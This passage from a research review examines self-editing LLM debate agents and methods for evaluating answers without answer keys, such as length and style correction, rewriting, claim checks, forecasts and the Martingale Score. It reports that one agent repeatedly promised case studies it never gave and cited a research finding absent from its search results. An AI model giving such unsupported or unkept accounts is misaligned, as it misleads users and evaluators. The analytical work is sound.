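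Bailey sees the agents' convergence as progress towards workable forms of governance. The self-editing technology positivist best supports this reading. On the first topic, it argued that algorithms could remove the need for consultation. By the ninth, it had taken in a real objection and accepted that communities should help set the measures of fairness, that early projects should be pilots, and that designers should examine who holds power. The corresponding agent with memory but no self-editing still offered automation as the answer.

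But Bailey chose and interpreted these examples without a blind comparison, and they cover only two personas. An agent that reads six others for forty-five rounds could pick up their terms without understanding the problem any better. The printed discussion of how to measure fairness shows in more detail what the reflections did.

#### A resolution that the agent kept repeating

In that discussion, the environmental scientist could reflect, edit its description and search the web. In its reflection after the first round, it wrote that it should avoid academic jargon and would offer case studies about sovereignty and technology. After the second, it wrote that it would offer case studies of indigenous-led projects, and it wrote similar plans after the third, fourth and fifth rounds.

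None of its later statements describes a particular case. In the second, the agent says that policies should draw on "place-based validation" but names no place. The fifth mentions the 2024 Core Carbon Principles, a standard for carbon credits, and the closing statement refers only to kinds of projects. The agent didn't do what it had resolved to do, though the reflections may have affected its wording, since it called for "tangible" examples in the first reflection and wrote of "tangible" outcomes in the next statement.

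Bailey treats such links between a reflection and the next statement as evidence of learning. These links suggest that the notes influenced the agent, but an agent can repeat a criticism's wording without answering it. The printed record doesn't include the same question asked again in neutral terms, so it can't establish genuine revision.

Evidence from the web had a similarly limited effect. According to the summary returned by the search before the third statement, some kinds of carbon credits fail to deliver the reductions they promise, and no peer-reviewed evidence had identified features that make credits consistently effective. The agent wrote only that verification was "contested" and that this showed the need for adaptive governance. In the same statement, it claimed that recent research shows hybrid governance improves transparency and reduces conflict, but that finding doesn't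 appear in the printed search results.

Sometimes a peer's argument did change the agent's position. On the sixth topic, the environmental scientist wrote in its reflection that it had not expected the point about indigenous peoples' legal rights. In its next statement, it supported minimum international standards for fairness for the first time. In later rounds, it again wanted to keep such standards separate from ecological accounting. Bailey calls this an exploration followed by a retraction, but the agent may instead have briefly deferred to a forceful peer.

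### Bailey's defences against a bias for style

To avoid rewarding rhetoric, Bailey did not give the agents a goal of winning the discussions, and he kept competitive language out of the prompts for the final answers.

Even so, the agents assessed whether their arguments had succeeded. The environmental scientist agent wrote in one reflection that a point had "resonated, especially with academic researchers", and in another that technical language had sometimes alienated its audience. The software may have encouraged this, since it kept a file on "opponents" and added "strategic lessons from previous debates" to the prompts.

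Pairing agents with the same persona rules out a preference for one role, but a judge can still prefer one of two economists because its writing sounds more expert.

Bailey also checked GPT-4.1's reliability as the judge. People judged a random 20% of the contests without knowing the conditions and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 80% of them. Qwen3-30B rejudged all the contests and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84%, and the conclusions did not change significantly. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect only the quirks of GPT-4.1.

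However, judges can agree because they share a preference unrelated to content. Suppose that one answer in every pair is longer, and that two judges each independently choose the longer one 90% of the time, whatever it says. They both choose the longer answer in 81% of contests and the shorter one in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. High agreement shows that the judges responded to something the answers had in common, but not what it was.

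Answer length could explain part of the difference in ratings. Both kinds of agent had to write between 200 and 400 words, so one answer could still be twice as long as another. Bailey doesn't report the lengths of the answers or adjust the ratings for them. The second model judge had also written half of the answers, and models may prefer answers from their own family, as described in the earlier section on judges.

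The agents with memory also got a different prompt for their final answers. It gave them a worldview, priorities, preferred evidence and notes, and asked them to show the strategic thinking and perspective they had developed through experience. The baseline got only its role and a shorter list of points to cover. Because the judge looked for strategic thinking and extensive experience, the longer prompt may have helped even if the notes contained nothing useful. This possible advantage affects every comparison with the baseline, but matters less when comparing memory alone with self-editing.

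The results are good evidence that self-editing changed the answers in a way that model and human judges usually preferred. They only weakly support the claim that the answers were more accurate or better reasoned, because Bailey didn't measure either. Bailey also lists as open questions what effect different numbers of agents and rounds have, whether the learning transfers to other topics, and whether the edited prompts stay stable over time.

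### Restoring a description without restoring the behaviour

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original description remedies a bad self-edit, using a single agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats.

While the edited description was in place, users repeatedly asked the agent for speed and confidence, and it could store these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. The agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security update despite incomplete information or approve a supplier contract. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the table shows the averages.

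| Condition | Short, decisive manner | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's score for decisiveness from 2.0 to 7.0. After the agent's visible description was restored to a careful one, its answers still scored 3.4 points higher than before the edit. Tallam divides this by the original 5-point increase to get the share of the change that remained, 0.68.

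Tallam concludes that a change spreads from the description into the memory and can then survive without the description. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the users' requests for speed also went into the memory, and remembering them might have led even an agent with the original description to answer quickly. Testing such an agent with the same users would show how much the edited description contributed.

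The study is also small, with one agent, five questions and one model as judge, and it involved no debate. It still demonstrates a practical problem for agents with several kinds of memory. Anyone can read an agent's description and compare it with an earlier version, but Tallam points out that reading its stored notes doesn't show how strongly they will influence later decisions.

The same problem could arise in Dialectica. Restoring ecological integrity to the environmental scientist's priorities would not change its notes, merged summaries or reflections, and the software keeps up to 100 recent reflections, enough for all forty-five rounds. The agent might keep arguing for hybrid governance because that recommendation is still in its notes. Since the model's weights never change, restoring both the description and all the notes would return the agent to its earlier state. Bailey could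 do this with the snapshots saved before and after every topic, but it would also erase anything useful the agent had learned since the snapshot.

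## How can improvement be tested when a question has no answer key?

When a question has no answer key, researchers usually ask a judge to compare two answers, as Bailey did with self-editing agents, and report how often each kind of answer wins. The win rate reflects everything that influenced the judge, so an agent might win 70% of its comparisons because it has better evidence or because it presents the same evidence at greater length.

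Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much an instruction about length can change a win rate. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model answers 805 typical user requests and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline model won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, but the longer answers may have contained more useful detail, so bias may not explain the whole 41-point difference.

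Researchers can try to separate content from presentation by correcting the ranking for style, rewriting the answers before the judge sees them, or checking individual claims and forecasts. They can also ignore the judge's preferences and examine how an agent's beliefs change.

### Correcting a ranking for length and style

The correction works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and separate influences on the judge can be added on this scale. Dubois and colleagues fit this equation to the judge's choices:

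log-odds of a win = model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + request term

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less than the one before. The request term accounts for requests that suit one model better than the other. Setting d to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

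After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The correction narrowed the range less for some other models. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4 varied by 13.8 percentage points before the correction (9.4% to 23.2%) and by 12.2 points after it (21.6% to 33.8%).

Corrected AlpacaEval rankings also agreed more closely with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Style influences people too, so closer agreement with these voters doesn't prove that the corrected rankings measure content.

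In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang therefore corrected the human votes as well. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the ranking: the length of a reply and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, they divided the difference between two replies by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

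The website, now called Arena, still uses this approach and publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added corrections for two biases in a new source of votes, one favouring the model on the left and the other favouring models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that also corrects for how long a reply takes to load.

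#### What the correction can remove by mistake

Suppose that self-editing agents win 70% of their comparisons with baseline agents, or log-odds of 0.85. Their answers typically have 400 words, and the baseline's have 200. On Arena's measure, that is a difference of 200/600, or 0.33. If the fitted coefficient for length is 1.8, length accounts for 1.8 × 0.33 = 0.60 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

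That figure is a fair estimate of the advantage in content only if the extra 200 words add nothing of value. If they answer a serious objection that the baseline ignores, the judge had a good reason to prefer the longer answer, and the correction removes real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone, but warn that better answers may also have a more positive tone.

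*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If every self-editing answer in the example were exactly twice as long as its rival, the length feature would never vary, so any division of the 0.85 between length and content would fit the votes equally well. Researchers could avoid this by telling both kinds of agent to write some short answers and some long ones.

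The correction also does not cover features that nobody has counted. For example, the jargon that Bailey's environmental scientist picked up could impress some judges without adding a heading or many words.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

Researchers can also remove differences in style between the answers. They have a model rewrite each answer in plain prose of a set length, without telling it which agent wrote the answer, and the judge compares only the rewritten versions.

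A judge impressed by one answer's vocabulary might overlook the reasoning in a plainer one. In an invented example about paying for forest protection, one answer reads, "Satellites may miss selective logging, so payments should perhaps wait for checks on the ground." The other calls for "a robust, adaptive verification architecture that harmonises remote sensing with community-anchored validation", which means combining satellite data with checks by local people. The two recommendations are similar, but only the first answer gives a reason.

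Rewriting can damage an answer, so its claims need a separate check:

1. Before rewriting, a checker lists every claim in the answer, with the reasons given for it and how certain the answer is about it.
2. The checker marks each item as kept, altered or missing in the rewritten version.
3. It then looks for claims in the new version that were not in the original, because the rewriter may have added knowledge of its own.
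4. People repeat the check on a sample. The sample includes versions from which the researchers have deliberately deleted a claim, to find out how often the checker misses one.

The judge should also compare the original answers. If the self-editing agents win 70% of the original comparisons and 56% of the rewritten ones, and the rewriting removed no claims, presentation probably accounts for the difference. If the rewriting did remove claims, that may have caused the drop.

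The evidence for rewriting as a test is indirect. Dubois and colleagues showed that an instruction about style can greatly change a win rate, but they didn't check whether the claims stayed the same. Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials of length and formatting because votes on existing replies can't rule out hidden causes. Rewriting is this kind of experiment because it changes the presentation directly and tries to keep the claims fixed.

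Some features of an answer belong to both its content and its presentation, so rewriting the presentation can change the content. For example, changing "may miss" to "miss" makes a sentence more direct but also strengthens the claim. A fixed length can force the rewriter to cut more from the fuller answer, and a capable rewriter may repair a confused argument so well that the weaker agent gets credit for the rewriter's work. Rewriting an answer in plain language also doesn't correct its false claims.

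### Checking claims and forecasts

Even a question without an answer key usually involves some facts. A checker can look for the research that Bailey's environmental scientist mentioned in support of hybrid governance, even though nobody can look up the right policy on carbon markets.

In claim-level scoring, a checker splits an answer into separate statements and compares each with reliable sources. Suppose one answer makes ten checkable claims, nine of them supported, and another makes twenty, fourteen of them supported. The first is more reliable, at 90% against 70%, but the second contains more supported claims. Researchers have to report both the percentage and the number of supported claims, because an agent could score 100% by stating one obvious fact, or raise its count by listing trivia. Experts could also agree in advance on which points matter most.

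The checker also makes mistakes, as the models did in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Vague statements are hard to check, since no source can refute the claim that verification needs to be "adaptive". Some disagreements aren't factual. For example, sources can show how long it takes to consult a community, but not how much delay is acceptable.

Forecasting questions can be scored once the outcome is known. An agent that has discussed carbon markets for forty-five rounds could state the probability that a particular standard will be in force by the end of next year, or that the price of a credit will exceed some level. When the date arrives, researchers could calculate the Brier score, the squared-error measure that Rahman and colleagues used for people's confidence. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

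Sounding certain doesn't improve this score. If an event has a true probability of 70%, an agent that states 70% has an expected score of 0.21. One that states 95% has an expected score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%.

The forecasting questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, and web searches must not reveal the outcomes. The test needs many questions because one surprising event can reverse the ranking of two agents. A good score shows only that an agent predicts events well. An agent could predict which climate policy a government will adopt without having a sound view of which one it should adopt.

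### Predicting which way a belief will move

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs no answer key because it examines how beliefs change. In Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how a rational agent should revise probabilities given evidence, the agent can't predict which way its belief will change next. If it expected more thought to make it more confident, it should already be more confident.

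Suppose an agent gives a proposition a probability of 0.6 and is about to read a report. It thinks the report is equally likely to raise its belief to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. The average of the two is 0.6, its present belief.

To test this, He and colleagues collect beliefs before and after a step of reasoning on many questions and fit a line:

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb is the change, β₀ is a constant and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁, which should be zero for a Bayesian agent. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves 0.04 further upward, on average, than one that starts at 0.5. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment, because beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

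They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts, opinions from a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned alone, step by step, or debated a copy of themselves that held the opposing position. The table shows the published scores, averaged over all models and prompts.

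| Questions | Reasoning alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

(He and colleagues report 0.086 for reasoning alone about papers, which matches their individual scores only if the three negative ones count as positive.)

When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Telling them to be critical of their own opinion made little difference overall. In a pooled analysis, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the averages support this only for forecasts and opinions. The comparison is also uncertain because the scores are per step, and a paragraph of private reasoning isn't equivalent to a speech in a debate.

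These beliefs are probabilities that GPT-4o assigned after reading each step as an independent observer. The debating models did not state their own, partly because models' token probabilities and stated confidence are unreliable guides to what they believe. A debate's score therefore measures how the exchange changed an outside reader's belief, not how it changed either debater's. Two people each rated about twenty problems and broadly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

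#### How the score relates to accuracy

On forecasts, combinations of model, prompt and method whose Martingale Scores were further from zero also had worse Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. One prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief, which could both increase entrenchment and worsen forecasts, but the association remained in analyses that controlled for factors such as the prompt. He et al. call the relationship causal, but this kind of comparison can't establish causation. In a figure caption, they claim the same association for paper acceptance, but in the limitations section they say the study did not demonstrate it.

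A Martingale Score near zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning. An agent that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero, however much evidence it ignores. A high score can also accompany an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. If further reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.8 and 0.2, its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its Martingale Score is 2. The high score correctly shows that the agent's first beliefs were not rational, but it doesn't mean that the reasoning did harm.

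#### Two different uses of a martingale

In Choi and colleagues' theorem, as in the principle from He and colleagues, an expected belief stays constant. The theorem concerns belief in the right answer, so on average a debate brings its idealised agents no closer to the truth. The principle concerns an agent's belief in a particular proposition, averaged over the evidence the agent expects to see, so an agent can satisfy it and still learn.

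The agent with the report becomes more accurate even though its average belief in the proposition stays at 0.6. Before it reads the report, the probability it gives to the right answer averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Afterwards, its belief is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, which give averages of 0.68 and 0.52, or 0.60 overall. Its expected Brier score also improves, from 0.24 to 0.20. A constant expected belief counts against debate in Choi and colleagues' theorem, which is about belief in the right answer, but is a sign of rational updating in the Martingale Score, which is about belief in the proposition.

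### A proposed experiment on self-editing agents

In Dialectica, judges preferred the agents after the agents had self-edited. The following design, which is this reference's own proposal, would test whether such agents had gained better content or only a more persuasive style.

All the agents would run on the same model and discuss the same topics. Four groups would debate, with different permissions:

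- The fixed group can't edit anything.
- The notes group can save factual claims, each with its source.
- The style group can edit the fields for debating style and communication style.
- The combined group can do both.

The software would reject notes without a factual claim, such as "use more case studies", because they would add style advice to the notes group. Every agent's worldview and priorities would stay fixed, since changing them can change both the content and the vocabulary of an answer.

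A fifth group would have the same permissions as the combined group, but its agents would read only their own earlier statements. As in the matched no-peer conditions of earlier experiments, they would have the same number of rounds and about the same amount of text and computation. Each group would need perhaps ten separate runs. Agents in the same run share whatever useful or misleading ideas come up, so the analysis should treat each run, not each answer, as the unit.

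After the last topic, the researchers would swap memories between agents with the same persona. An economist agent that had never debated would get the notes of one that had, and the one that had debated would get the other's empty file. The researchers would swap the style fields separately. Together, the swaps would transfer everything the agents had learned.

Every agent would then answer new questions from the same prompt template. Judges would compare the answers without knowing which group each came from, first with the answers rewritten in a common style and later in their original form. Other checkers would score the claims in the answers, and the agents would make forecasts.

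| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The notes group beats the fixed group on rewritten answers and has more supported claims | Saved facts improve content |
| The style group wins with original answers but not with rewritten ones, and no claims were lost | Its advantage lies in presentation |
| The style group also wins with rewritten answers | Style instructions change which points an agent makes, or the rewriting left some of the style in place |
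| The combined group gains more than the notes and style groups together | Each kind of edit makes the other more useful |
| Reflection without peers does as well as the combined group | Repeated reflection explains the gain, and peers add little |
| The combined group does better than reflection without peers | Reading peers contributes something that reflection does not |
| A newcomer improves when it gets a debater's notes, and the debater gets worse without them | The improvement is in the notes |
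| The notes help only the agent that wrote them | They work only together with that agent's edited style fields |
| Judges prefer the rewritten answers, but claims and forecasts are no better | The reasoning may be better in ways these tests miss, or the judges may be rewarding plausible content |
| No group differs from the fixed group | Self-editing has little effect, or the experiment is too small to detect it |

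If judges preferred the rewritten answers but the claims and forecasts were no better, experts could read a sample of the answers and mark whether each one adequately addresses the main objection to its position. They would sometimes disagree, but they would be judging a specific step in the argument, so an answer couldn't pass just by sounding experienced.
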